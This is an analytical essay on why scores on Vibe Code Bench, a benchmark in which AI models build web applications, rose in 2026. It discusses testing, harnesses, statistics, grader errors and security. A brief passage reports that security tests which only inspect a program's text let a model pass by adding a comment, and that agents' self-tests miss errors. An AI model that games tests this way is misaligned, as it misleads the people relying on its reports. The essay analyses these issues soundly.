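The best open-weight models improved about as much as the best closed models from March to June, and had partly caught up by November. In Tran and colleagues' March ranking, GLM-5 was the best open-weight model with 23.4%, 38 points behind GPT-5.3-Codex. In June, GLM-5.2 was 26 points behind Fable 5. The gap was a third smaller in points but still 1.7 in log-odds, because the closed models had reached the range where the same improvement adds fewer points. By November, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 was six points behind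 Fable 5.2, or 0.75 in log-odds.

Progress on one benchmark also didn't always match progress on others. In June, Vals AI's *GLM 5.2 is the new open-weight SOTA on the Vals Index* (2026) described GLM-5.2 as close behind Opus 4.7, a model two months older, on an average over several kinds of work. On Vibe Code Bench alone, GLM-5.2 was seven points behind.

### Other benchmarks over the same months

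Scores on HumanEval, a set of small Python problems, took almost four years to rise from 28.8% to 99.4%. Scores on Vibe Code Bench rose by most of that amount in one year. But models were improving more slowly when older benchmarks came out, so benchmarks from the same period as Vibe Code Bench make a better comparison.

On SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to existing software, OpenAI reported 77.9% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, as Willison noted at the time. By August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.0% in Vals AI's run. That is a gain of 19 points, compared with 66 points on Vibe Code Bench between GPT-5.1 and Fable 5. But the failure rate fell by a similar factor on both benchmarks, 7.4 on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on Vibe Code Bench. Much of the apparent difference in speed comes from SWE-bench Verified having started higher, though its two scores also come from different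 harnesses.

Scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work, rose more slowly than scores on Vibe Code Bench, at least between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, which came out about five months apart. Vals AI tested both models on both benchmarks. From GPT-5.5 to Opus 5.5, the score rose from 76.4% to 87.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and from 69.8% to 90.3% on Vibe Code Bench. Opus 5.5 had about half as many failures as GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and less than a third as many on Vibe Code Bench.

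Scores on ProofBench, which tests whether models can write mathematical proofs that a computer accepts, seem to have risen even faster. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 reached 56%, while earlier OpenAI models had scored below 20%. By September, Claude Fable 5.1 had a perfect score. But part of this rise came from repairs to the benchmark. Claude Opus 5 scored 78% on the original version and 99% after Vals AI corrected some of the problems and gave the computer more time to check long proofs. Someone who plotted the published scores without noting the new version would wrongly attribute those 21 points to better models. Using GPT-5.1's old score on Vibe Code Bench can lead to the same error.

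Scores were still far from the top on ProgramBench, another programming benchmark that Vals AI runs. Opus 5 fully solved 3.0% of the tasks and Opus 5.5 solved 18.5%. Those two models were less than two points apart on Vibe Code Bench, so the flat record score there in the summer of 2026 doesn't mean models had stopped getting better at programming.

### Expectations at launch

The launch included no dated forecast to compare with these results. Krishnan wrote in November 2025 that he would like to see the benchmark saturated "one day", and that until then there were "still more hills to climb". He also expected better models to make much of the advice in the system prompt unnecessary. Fable 5 passed 90% less than seven months later.

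Even the benchmark's own publications lagged behind the latest scores. Tran and colleagues presented their paper at a conference on 27 May 2026. According to the program, the best models completed only 58% of the tasks, but Opus 4.7 had scored 71.0% the month before. Two weeks after the talk, the record was 90.4%.

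## What explains the rise?

Between February and November 2026, the top score on Vibe Code Bench rose from 61.8% to 93.8%. Vals AI announced no change to the tasks, the five-hour limit or the harness in those months, so better models must account for most of the rise. The newer models left fewer applications completely broken and finished more of the features in the rest. More testing, more reasoning and training on similar work are all plausible causes of this improvement, but experiments have only partly separated their effects.

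### Applications that score zero

A model's scores on individual applications often fall into two clusters, one for those that mostly fail and one for those that mostly work. Tran and colleagues reported in March 2026 that of the 250 applications built by the top five models, 32 (12.8%) scored zero and 22 (8.8%) were perfect. Among the bottom five models, 183 of 250 (73.2%) scored zero.

Most of these applications started but failed every workflow. Only 35 of the bottom five models' applications failed to start, so at least 148 of the failures were applications that ran. A single mistake can make every workflow fail. In a common one described by Vals AI, the model gives the front end the database's address through a setting that takes effect only when the program runs, but the front end needs the address earlier, while the tools are assembling its files. The page may then load normally but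 be unable to reach the database, so nobody can sign up.

A model's score is the product of two numbers:

score = share of applications above zero × average score of those applications

The top five models scored above zero on 87.2% of applications and averaged 63.7% on those, which gives an overall average of 55.6%. The bottom five scored above zero on 26.8% and averaged 34.9% on those, which gives 9.3%. If the bottom five had left as few applications at zero as the top five, with no other improvement, they would have averaged 30%. If they had matched the top five only on the applications that scored above zero, they would have averaged 17%. This supports Tran and colleagues' claim that models improve mainly by reducing complete failures.

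But that can't be the main reason for the later rise. Even if the top five had turned every zero into a perfect application, their average would have been only 68.4%. Fable 5.2 scored 93.8%, so at least 25 points of the rise had to come from improving applications that already worked in part.

### Missing features, blocked users and payments

Tran and colleagues also sorted the failed workflows in applications that did start.

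| Type of failure | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing feature | 46.7% | The specification asks for a search, but there is none |
| Login or permissions | 20.4% | Sign-up doesn't work, or a user can't get the right role |
| Wrongly blocked action | 14.8% | The database refuses a change that the user should be able to make |
| Display or navigation | 6.0% | The user can't get from one page to another |
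| Wrong data or server logic | 1.9% | The application saves incorrect data |
| Other | 10.2% | |

Blocked actions often came from mistakes in row-level security, the database rules that control which records each user can read or change. The mix of failures differed between models. Missing features made up 58.5% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's failures, while login and permission problems made up 30.3% of GPT-5.2-Codex's. The overall shares describe weak models better than leading ones, because weak models produced more of the failed workflows.

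Even the best models scored lower on applications that needed outside services for payments and email. GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 71.3% on the 37 test applications that needed neither, and 29.6% on the seven that needed both. Opus 4.6 fell from 63.6% to 41.6%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 38.4% to 3.6%. Seven applications are a small sample, and they may also be more complicated in other ways.

Later models must have improved a great deal on applications that need payments, email or both. Thirteen of the 50 test applications do, and GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 35% on them. Even if Fable 5.2 built the other 37 perfectly, it must have averaged at least 76% on these 13 to score 93.8% overall. By the same arithmetic, it must have averaged at least 61% on the eight applications where the March models scored lowest, compared with 13% for GPT-5.3-Codex.

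Models fix some kinds of mistakes much more readily than others. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark in which agents keep changing a web application in response to new requests, recorded errors after each of 320 requests. Failed tool calls, such as an attempt to replace text that isn't in the file, had almost no correlation with the agents' grades (a rank correlation of −0.06), because the agent sees the failure and corrects it in the next step. Errors in the running application correlated strongly with lower grades (−0.72). With one small Qwen model, the application failed to build after only 2.5% of requests but had runtime errors after 36.6%. An agent that never opens the application can easily miss runtime errors.

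### Browser use and the score

In November 2025, Krishnan already thought the biggest reason Qwen and GLM models had unexpectedly beaten Gemini 2.5 and the Grok models was that the Qwen and GLM models tested their work before submitting it.

Tran and colleagues then found that, among the 16 models, those that used the browser more times per application tended to score higher. The correlation was r = 0.72, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one. It was still 0.72 after they corrected for how long each model worked. The number of file edits had almost no relation to the score (r = 0.09).

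Sixteen models give only a rough estimate of a correlation. The usual way to calculate its uncertainty is to convert r to

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

which has a standard error of 1/√(n − 3) for n models. Here z is 0.91 and its standard error is 0.28. Converted back, the 95% interval for r runs from about 0.35 to 0.90. Some relationship is therefore likely, but it could be modest or very strong. Even this interval is probably too narrow, because it assumes 16 independent models. Ten of them came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and Opus 4.6 appears twice, with and without extended reasoning.

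The correlation also doesn't show that browser use raised the scores. Stronger models may both write better code and test more. In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran its finished program in every trial, while a Gemini Flash model never did. Broken code could also reduce browser use, since an application that won't start has no pages to click through. Three of the lower-scoring models could not see images, which made a browser less useful to them.

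Comparing two closely related models removes some of these differences. GPT-5.2 made 26.4 browser calls per application and scored 53.5%, while GPT-5.2-Codex made 9.4 and scored 37.9%. GPT-5.2 scored zero on nine applications and had perfect scores on six, while GPT-5.2-Codex scored zero on 14 and had a perfect score on one. Tran and colleagues write that self-testing explains the gap, but GPT-5.2 also ran at a higher reasoning setting, worked for 83 minutes instead of 32, and made roughly 190 tool calls of all kinds per application, compared with about 110. The extra browser calls may have helped, but this comparison can't separate their effect from that of the additional reasoning and work.

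### What happens when agents get a tester

We can answer the question better with an experiment that changes only the testing. Liang and colleagues ran one with their browser-testing system on 20 applications from WebGen-Bench. Agents in the basic condition received the same tests as the others but couldn't run them. The other conditions used three ways of organizing the testing and repairs.

| Model that built the applications | Model that tested them | Change in accuracy |
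|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +15.5 to +23.7 points |
| Qwen3.5 | Qwen3.5 | −4.4 to +4.8 points |
| Qwen3.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +6.8 to +9.4 points |

As the tester, Qwen3.5 often mistook its own errors in the browser for faults in the application. It marked 56.2% of its test runs as failures, while Sonnet marked 21.3%. The programming agent then spent its limited repair rounds on features that already worked, and in one of the three setups it gave up on 48.8% of all features, compared with 12.1% when Sonnet was the tester. So a model must be good enough at testing before testing helps it, which is one way general improvement could cause a sudden rise in scores.

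The gains would probably be smaller on Vibe Code Bench. Liang and colleagues' agents repaired their applications using the same human-written tests that later determined their scores, whereas on Vibe Code Bench a model has to work out for itself what to check. Agents' own tests often miss errors. In *FeatureArc* (2026), where agents add features to a program in stages, work that passed the agent's own tests at the end of a stage passed the hidden tests only 52.7% of the time. When the previous stage had failed, the rate was 24.5%, because agents rarely noticed their earlier errors.

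Models also don't reliably test in a browser unless instructed to. In *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), where agents look for bugs in interactive software, GPT-5.6 Luna opened a browser on all 200 tasks with an instruction to do so and on two without it. Its pass rate was 39.5% without the instruction and 42.0% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. GLM 5.3's pass rate rose more, from 31.5% to 43.5%. Vibe Code Bench's prompt includes a firm instruction to test, so some of the differences in browser use there may reflect how closely models follow instructions.

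Mehta (2026) found that giving Claude Opus 4.7 a tool for testing in the browser raised the median cost by 42% to 68% but didn't make the application work better. The study, *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation*, compared 90 builds of the same application, a shared board for team discussions. The agents used the tool every time, but the applications already averaged about 41 out of 42 points, which left little to gain. More than half of first-attempt failures involved installing or starting the program, where a browser is of little use.

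Liang and colleagues' results are compatible with Mehta's if testing helps mainly when it covers what goes wrong. Mehta's agents could build and run their programs on their own command line, but a person then ran the programs on a Windows computer, where some failed for reasons the agents could not have seen. Vibe Code Bench avoids most of this problem by letting the model use the same start command as the testers, which may be why none of the top models' applications failed to start there.

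### Reasoning effort, images and tokens

Mehta's builds improved much more when the model reasoned for longer. At the "high" setting, 5 of 18 Opus 4.7 builds (28%) were perfect at the first attempt. At the next setting up, 16 of 18 (89%) were, and the median cost was only between 9% and 29% higher. The study covers one application, one person graded the builds, and Mehta didn't assign the settings at random, but the difference is too large to be luck alone.

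Adding a paragraph that asked for an attractive design removed the benefit, and only one build in six was perfect at either setting. Moving cards between columns failed especially often, probably because more elaborate pages are easier to get wrong. Vibe Code Bench's system prompt also asks for beautiful designs, which could be lowering models' scores for working features.

Tran and colleagues varied reasoning effort on 20 of their own applications. Scores rose with effort for the GPT model they tested and for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not for Opus 4.6. They explain that the setting only guides Opus 4.6, which adjusts how much it reasons on its own. In another experiment with 20 applications, they blocked image input. This lowered the scores of GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro but made little difference to Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning. All three still scored higher than the open-weight models,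 so image input explains only part of their lead. With 20 applications and the scatter typical of these models, each average has a standard error of about seven points, so the experiments could have missed small effects.

If more computing per application were behind the recent rise, newer models should use more tokens. Several use far fewer.

| Model | Tokens per application | Time | Score on version 1.1.1 |
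|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 64.0 million | 39 minutes | 71.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 21.7 million | 75 minutes | 75.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 13.9 million | 48 minutes | 79.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 16.4 million | 39 minutes | 77.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 7.1 million | 44 minutes | 78.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57.4 million | 58 minutes | 78.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34.7 million | 41 minutes | 83.5% |

GPT-6.2 Sol scored eight points more than GPT-6 Sol while using about a fifth as many tokens. Some high scorers did use many tokens, such as Claude Sonnet 5.5, which used 117 million and came second. But GLM 5.3 Flash used 146 million and scored 19.4%. An agent can also use many tokens because it keeps failing.

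Token counts cover only the work models do during the test. Labs may have used much more computing power to train the newer models, and that could well be a cause of the rise.

### One model in several harnesses

On Vibe Code Bench too, GPT-5.5's score depends on the harness. In Vals AI's tests, it scored about 70% in OpenHands, 67.4% in a harness from the company Factory and 58.2% in OpenAI's Codex. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 82.7% in OpenHands and 77.5% in Anthropic's Claude Code.

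Surprisingly, both models did worse in their developers' own tools. Vals AI wrote its system prompt while watching models work in OpenHands, so the prompt may suit that harness best. The five-point difference for Opus 4.8 could also be partly chance, but the 12-point difference for GPT-5.5 is harder to explain that way.

Other benchmarks don't show the same advantage for OpenHands. Vaughan (2026) reports that on ICAE-Bench, where agents build projects from vague requirements, models scored lower in OpenHands than in Claude Code, by between 5.5 points (Opus 4.8) and 21.8 points (GPT-5.5). In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, changing the harness moved a model's pass rate by at most eight points, but tokens per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40. No harness is best for every kind of task, and the choice often affects token use more than the pass rate.

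A better harness could explain some of GPT-5.3-Codex's jump between versions 1.0 and 1.1, because Vals AI revised its harness, a version of OpenHands, in February 2026. The tasks and the evaluator changed at the same time, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from the harness. Vals AI has announced no revision since then, but small updates can still matter. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) describes new releases of a harness that passed the project's usual software tests but made its agents less effective or less efficient. An unannounced change might move scores by a few points in either direction, but it is unlikely to account for a rise of 32 points.

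### Practice on similar applications

A laboratory that wanted a higher score could train its model to build web applications, though the held-out set should stop it from training on the test tasks. Tran and colleagues first called the validation set (the other 50 specifications) public, but called it private in a later version of their paper. According to the benchmark's web page in December 2026, a plan for access was still due "in the coming weeks". Keeping the validation set private gives developers fewer examples to train on, but it also stops outsiders from using it to check Vals AI's results.

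Solutions to the held-out test tasks may be public. Tran and colleagues link to what they describe as the full set of applications and work records from the models they tested. They don't say which specifications these cover, but all the scores in their paper come from the test set. If the collection includes the test-set runs, a later model could have learned from those solutions.

Keeping a test set secret does not prevent developers from training models on similar applications. Such training raised an open model's score on WebGen-Bench from 9.5% to 38.2%. Vals AI has published its system prompt, its version of OpenHands, the Zeeter specification and Zeeter's ten workflows, and has described how it wrote the tasks. A laboratory could use the same method to write thousands of similar tasks.

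Practice of this kind also needs automatic grading, which already exists. *FullStack-Agent* (2026), which presents a method for improving how agents build web applications, uses one agent to operate the finished site and a language model to grade it from 1 to 5. A site gets a 5 only if every function works. Training could reward a model for high grades, which would teach it to build applications that pass a browser agent's checks. Many of the habits it learned, such as checking that login works before submitting the site, would also help real users.

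The laboratories publish little about the tasks they train on, so the evidence that they trained for building whole applications is only indirect. In November 2025, Krishnan guessed that Chinese laboratories had not done so at all, because most of the sites that Qwen and GLM models made had no styling. In the March ranking, MiniMax M2.5 was 47 points behind the leader, despite its strong results on SWE-bench. By December, MiniMax-M4 was only seven points behind the leader under the stricter grading. A company that had begun to train for this kind of work would show such a pattern. But general progress in programming probably also played a large part, since failure rates on SWE-bench Verified and Vibe Code Bench fell by about the same amount.

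Comparing each model's scores on the validation and test sets could show whether it had learned the validation tasks themselves, but Tran and colleagues report only test scores. The comparison would also be imprecise. If the standard error were 4.7 points on each set, as for GPT-5.3-Codex, the difference would have a standard error of 6.6 points, so chance could explain a gap of up to 13 points. For a model as consistent as Fable 5, chance could explain a gap of up to about six points. Practice on similar applications would probably raise both scores by about the same amount, so the comparison would not detect it.

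## What does a score above 90 percent leave unknown?

On 11 November 2026, seven models scored between 90.3% and 93.8% on Vibe Code Bench. The evaluator marked nearly everything the tests check in their applications as working. But the scores don't establish which of the seven is best, or whether the remaining failures are faults in the applications or mistakes in the testing. Tran and colleagues also didn't measure security, code quality or visual design.

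### Seven models within 3.5 points

Random error shrinks near the top of the scale because no application can score above 100%. Any score a between 0 and 100 satisfies a² ≤ 100a, so the average of the squared scores is at most 100ā. The variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average, which makes it at most ā(100 − ā). For 50 applications, this gives

SE ≤ √(ā(100 − ā) / 49)

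Fable 5.2 averages 93.77%, so its standard error can be at most about 3.5 points. It would be that large only if every application scored either 0% or 100%, so the real figure is probably much smaller. Fable 5's standard error was 2.1 points, half its maximum of 4.2. If the same proportion holds for Fable 5.2, its standard error is about 1.7 points and its 95% interval runs from roughly 90% to 97%. The models in fourth to seventh place have scores level with the bottom of that range.

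The models in those four places on the list are within 0.18 points of one another. One workflow in an average application counts for more than that. Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon are 0.07 points apart, which is less than one workflow counts for even in an application with 23 workflows.

### Comparing models task by task

Comparing two models on each application, as Vals AI did with single agents and teams, can separate them better. If the scores of models A and B have standard deviations s_A and s_B across applications, and r is the correlation between them, the standard error of the average difference is

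SE = √((s_A² + s_B² − 2·r·s_A·s_B) / 50)

The correlation is positive when both models tend to struggle with the same applications. Those shared difficulties cancel out in the differences. Fable 5's standard error corresponds to a standard deviation of about 15 points. If two models both have that standard deviation, the 3.5-point gap between first and seventh place compares with its error as follows:

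| Correlation | Standard error of the difference | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 points | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.1 points | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.3 points | 2.6 |

Statisticians usually call a gap clear only when it is at least about two standard errors, so whether this one is clear depends on a correlation that Vals AI has not published. In Vals AI's study of teams, the 95% interval for GPT-6 Sol was still plus or minus five points. If the differences between the leading models' results are as irregular, even this method can't distinguish first place from seventh.

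Chance alone could also produce a ranking like this one. With a correlation of 0.5, the scores of seven equally good models would typically span about four points.

Under the same assumptions, Vals AI would need about 460 applications to confirm Fable 5.2's lead of 1.4 points over Claude Sonnet 5.5. Building the same 50 applications several times would be easier, and it would reduce the effect of luck on the scores. It would show more reliably which model is better at these 50 tasks, but not which is better at others. At $22.13 per application, five full runs of Fable 5.2 would cost about $5,500 before testing.

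When scores are this close, other measures can matter more. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested models on 21 tasks in Ruby on Rails, a toolkit for building web applications. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 tied for first place with 58 successes in 63 runs. But Fable 5.1's runs cost $75 in total and took a median of 5.4 minutes each, while Opus 5's cost $120 and took 9.7 minutes. The top seven models on Vibe Code Bench also differ far more in price than in score.

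### What marking errors do to a flawless application

Suppose a model builds a Zeeter with no faults, and the evaluator wrongly fails each substep with probability e, independently of the others. Under the 90% rule, a workflow of n substeps has no room for error if n is below 10, so its chance of passing is

P = (1 − e)ⁿ

The longer Zeeter workflows, with 10 or 11 substeps, can survive one wrong mark:

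P = (1 − e)ⁿ + n·e·(1 − e)ⁿ⁻¹

| Substeps | Workflows in Zeeter | Chance of passing, e = 1% | Chance of passing, e = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 94.1% | 88.6% |
| 7 | 1 | 93.2% | 86.8% |
| 8 | 1 | 92.3% | 85.1% |
| 9 | 1 | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| 10 | 1 | 99.6% | 98.4% |
| 11 | 2 | 99.5% | 98.0% |
| **Expected score** | | **95.2%** | **90.4%** |

At an error rate of 2%, a flawless Zeeter would get full marks only about 36% of the time.

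The same calculation limits how often the evaluator can be wrong. If every application in the test set resembled Zeeter and the evaluator wrongly failed more than about 1.3% of working substeps, even flawless applications would score below 93.8%. But workflows in the test set are longer on average, and if all of them had 11 substeps, the limit would be about 3.7%. So if the errors are random, the evaluator can't be wrongly failing more than a few percent of the working substeps in Fable 5.2's applications.

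That is reassuring, because the evaluator and people disagreed on nearly 14% of substeps in the agreement study. If the evaluator had wrongly failed working substeps at even half that rate, flawless applications with 11-substep workflows would average only about 82%. The evaluator may make fewer mistakes in well-built applications, or most of its mistakes may be passing broken substeps. Its wrong failures could also be concentrated in a few workflows, and several in one workflow lower the score no more than two would.

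Wrong passes make the true quality harder to work out. If q is the share of workflows that really work, f the share of working ones that the evaluator fails, and g the share of broken ones that it passes, then

observed score = q(1 − f) + (1 − q)g

Suppose the evaluator passes 20% of broken workflows. If it never fails a working one, a score of 93.8% would mean that 92% of the workflows really work. If it also fails 4% of the working ones, the same score would mean that 97% work. In that second case, working workflows marked as broken would account for more than half of the missing 6.2 points, and a model whose workflows all worked would score only 96%. A true difference of four points between models would also appear as three.

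### Faulty tests among the last failures

Faulty tests matter more as scores rise. If 2% of the workflows were impossible to pass, they would make up 5% of the failures for a model that scores 60% and about a third for one that scores 93.8%. Vals AI has not said how many workflows contained the faulty steps it found in November.

Some tests in SWE-bench Verified reject correct solutions, but tests can also accept wrong ones. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in tests it reused from an existing collection of software vulnerabilities. Many of those tests searched the program's text instead of checking what the program did. A model could sometimes pass a security test by adding the right comment, a note that has no effect when the program runs.

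Five security experts, working with an AI agent, rewrote the tests for all 226 vulnerabilities chosen from that collection. Then, in control runs for each task, a correct reference solution had to pass and an unfinished program had to fail. In another control, the team pasted the lines of the correct repair into a vulnerable program as comments. A security test that accepted this program was invalid because it was checking the program's text. Of 326 candidate scenarios, 247 passed all the checks.

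Vals AI can't copy the whole procedure without a correct reference version of each application, but it can use the stored applications that models built for a similar purpose. If one model passes a workflow and a person confirms the result, the workflow is possible. A workflow that every leading model fails is worth checking, since it may be faulty or just hard. In Kryukov and Petrov's test, for example, Fable 5.1 failed five runs, three of them probably on the same task, the only one it never solved.

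### A Zeeter that accepts any password

A functional test can use a list of clicks to check that people can do what they are supposed to do. Security is harder to test this way because the test has to check for anything they shouldn't be able to do.

Zeeter's members should be able to edit and delete only their own posts. But in the workflow that tests this, one member writes, edits and deletes a post, and no other member tries to delete it. Every sign-in in the workflows also uses a correct password. A Zeeter that accepted any password and let every member delete anyone's posts could therefore pass all ten workflows and score 100%. The tests check that guests can't like, comment, follow or post, but only by looking at which options the page shows. They don't send a forbidden request directly to the server, as an attacker would.

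Other applications in the benchmark, especially the company tools, may have stricter tests of permissions. The system prompt includes some security advice, such as never to turn off the database's access rules. The model also has a tool that lists security warnings about its database, but its score doesn't depend on using it. Tran and colleagues let visitors try some of the applications on the benchmark's web page, but ask them not to enter sensitive personal data or reuse a password.

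### Programs that work and can be attacked

Wu and colleagues measured how often working code is also secure. They turned each of 150 real vulnerabilities into three tasks: filling in a function, writing a whole file, and rebuilding a larger part of the program. The instructions described what the code should do without mentioning security. Hidden tests then checked whether the code worked and whether an attack on the running program succeeded.

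The six models passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of the 450 tasks, but they passed both the functional and security tests on only 16.4% to 25.1%. Claude Fable 5 did best, though about seven in ten of its working solutions were still vulnerable to the attack.

In one task, Kimi K3 rebuilt a feature that imports data from an uploaded archive. It wrote 207 lines, compiled the program, wrote 33 checks of its own and fixed a bug they revealed. The result passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests because the file reader it used let an uploaded file create any kind of object inside the program. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a safe version of the same reader.

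The models did best on weaknesses that ordinary careful programming prevents. They produced working and secure code in 34.3% of attempts at memory-safety tasks, where a program must not read or write outside its allocated memory. The rate was 18.3% for access control, which determines who may do what, and 0.7% for tasks where the program must not reveal certain data. The last two kinds of task require anticipating how people might misuse the program.

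Models that scored higher on Vibe Code Bench did not always produce secure code more often. Kimi K3 scored about 85% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 80.5%, but Kimi K3 had the lowest rate of working and secure code, 16.4%, compared with 24.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Users can improve these results by asking. Wu and colleagues added one sentence to every task, asking for code that was secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities:

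| Model | Working and secure | With the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% |

The reminder hardly changed how often the code worked. So the models could often have written safer code without being reminded, but didn't. Even with the reminder, most solutions were still insecure.

These percentages don't apply to ordinary applications. Every task was built around a known weakness, and Wu and colleagues favored difficult cases from large projects. Some models also reproduced the original program from memory, including its vulnerability, which is less likely when a model builds something new.

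### Two hundred applications on the public internet

In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026), Deng, Fan and Meng examined applications that people had published. They collected 9,041 open-source projects made with Claude Code or Lovable, in which AI had written at least 90% of the code, and picked 200 at random from the web applications that were online.

AI agents audited each application four times, using two models and two sets of security instructions. The team removed duplicates from the 11,150 reports, and another agent tried to confirm the rest with harmless attacks. A vulnerability counted only if two people then agreed that an attacker could exploit it. That left 1,186 vulnerabilities in 182 of the 200 applications (91%). The team rated about two thirds of them high or critical.

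The most common problem was broken access control, which affected 64% of the applications. In one application, the login code contained a note to add the password check later, but nobody had added it. A browser test that logs in with the right password would still pass. Another application, from a healthcare provider, exposed a large amount of customer information.

The study shows that an application can work well enough for its owner to publish it and still have serious security problems. Deng and colleagues didn't audit a comparable group of applications written by people, so the study doesn't show that AI-built ones are less secure. An audit this thorough would find many vulnerabilities in human-written applications too. The AI-built applications also came from a mix of models, some of them probably much weaker than the current leaders. Deng and colleagues found that a harness designed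 for security and prompts asking for production-ready software reduced the number of vulnerabilities the most, though neither removed them all.

Security tests also need to cover what an agent does while it works, not only the finished code. An agent that installs software and publishes applications can do damage in the process, for example by installing a fake package. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that most benchmarks and defenses are still designed for an assistant that only makes suggestions.

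### Extending the same program again and again

Vibe Code Bench ends when the model submits its application, so it doesn't test whether the model can make the changes that users usually want later. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an agent keeps extending its own program.

SlopCodeBench has 36 problems with a total of 196 stages, called checkpoints, and each problem has three to eight of them. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python code. The agent then has to add support for two more languages, search by code structure, automatic corrections, and finally support for three further languages. At every checkpoint, the agent sees its existing code and the new requirements, but not its earlier conversation or the tests. An agent that wrote the first version for Python alone may have to rewrite much of it.

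A checkpoint counts as solved only if the program passes all the new tests and all those from earlier checkpoints. GPT-5.5 did best, solving 14.8% of checkpoints, and none of the 15 models solved a whole problem. The scores are low partly because of this strict rule, since one early mistake can make every later checkpoint fail. When only the new tests counted, GPT-5.5 solved 28.1%.

Newer models have hardly improved on the strict measure. GPT-6 Astra leads with 16.3% on *SlopCode Bench*, a leaderboard run by Snorkel AI, which supports the SlopCodeBench project. Between the same two models, the score on Vibe Code Bench rose from 69.9% to 89.6%. The programs in SlopCodeBench are command-line tools and web services without a visual interface, so repeated changes may not be the only reason for the difference. Still, models that get better at building an application once may not get better at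 changing it later.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured the code itself. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match known wasteful patterns. Erosion measures how much of a program's complexity has piled up in a few complicated functions. For each function f,

mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

where CC is the number of independent paths through the function and SLOC is its number of lines. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a CC above 10.

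Erosion increased during 77% of the runs, and verbosity during 75.5%. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding cases to the main function, which grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. On average, the agents' code scored 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 for 473 Python projects from public repositories. Some newer models do better. GPT-6 Astra's verbosity at its highest setting was 0.16, below the average for those projects, but its erosion was still 0.56.

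It is less clear how much harm this does. Erosion had almost no correlation with whether the agent passed the next checkpoint (−0.02) and only a weak one with the cost of the next checkpoint (0.17). The number of lines of code predicted both better. Instructions to write cleaner code cut GPT-5.5's erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of checkpoints it solved also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. These results don't show that erosion makes an agent's next change fail, though it may still matter to a person who has to read the code.

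Programmers who review code check more than whether it works. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark that gives a solution no credit if it has any problem that would make a project's maintainers reject it. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score on its 50 hardest tasks in June 2026, at 13.4%, but scored 82.7% on Vibe Code Bench. Cognition sells a programming agent and designed the test itself, and the two benchmarks use different tasks, but part of the gap probably comes from testing whether code is acceptable as well as whether it works.

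### Repairing, hardening, replacing and retiring

When scores on a benchmark are near the maximum, repairing faulty tests can make the remaining failures more meaningful. Repairs usually raise scores, so a new model's result can't be compared with an old model's unless the old model is graded again. GPT-5.1's score on version 1.1 appears to have been copied, which shows how easily such comparisons can go wrong.

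Makers can also harden a benchmark with a stricter pass rule, as Vals AI did in version 1.1.1. It regraded the stored applications, so scores stayed comparable over time without new builds. The rule also left more room between the top scores and 100%. Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-6 Sol doubled from 6 points to 12, while the upper limit on Fable 5.2's standard error rose only from 3.5 points to 5.3. Its lead over Fable 5.1 grew much less, from 3.5 points to 4.8. However, a stricter rule can't catch faults that the tests never check for, so the Zeeter that accepts any password would still score 100%.

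New tasks can test things the old ones didn't, but their scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones. Snorkel AI lists Terminal-Bench 3.0, 4.0 and 4.1 side by side. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 64.8% on version 4.0 and 65.8% on version 4.1, so those two are probably about equally hard. It had scored 87.6% on version 2.1 in Vals AI's run. Someone who saw only the name "Terminal-Bench" could conclude that the model had become much worse. Readers can roughly convert scores between the old and new versions if several of the same models are run on both, which is possible only while those models are still available.

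Retiring a benchmark, as Vals AI did with SWE-bench Verified, saves the cost of running it and preserves the old scores, but leaves out later models. A cheap benchmark can instead stay in use as a minimum requirement. A low score then suggests a problem with a new model or its setup, though a full score provides little information.

### Nine tests and a perfect score

Scores on SvelteBench have passed 90 percent. Svelte is a toolkit for building the parts of a web page, and its fifth version introduced a new way of writing them. *This AI model writes Svelte 5 code PERFECTLY* (Khromov, 2025) explains that most models struggled with the new version because their training data contained few examples of it. The benchmark asks a model to write small components, such as a counter, and runs fixed tests on them. *Svelte Bench* (Svelte Themes) traces this method to HumanEval.

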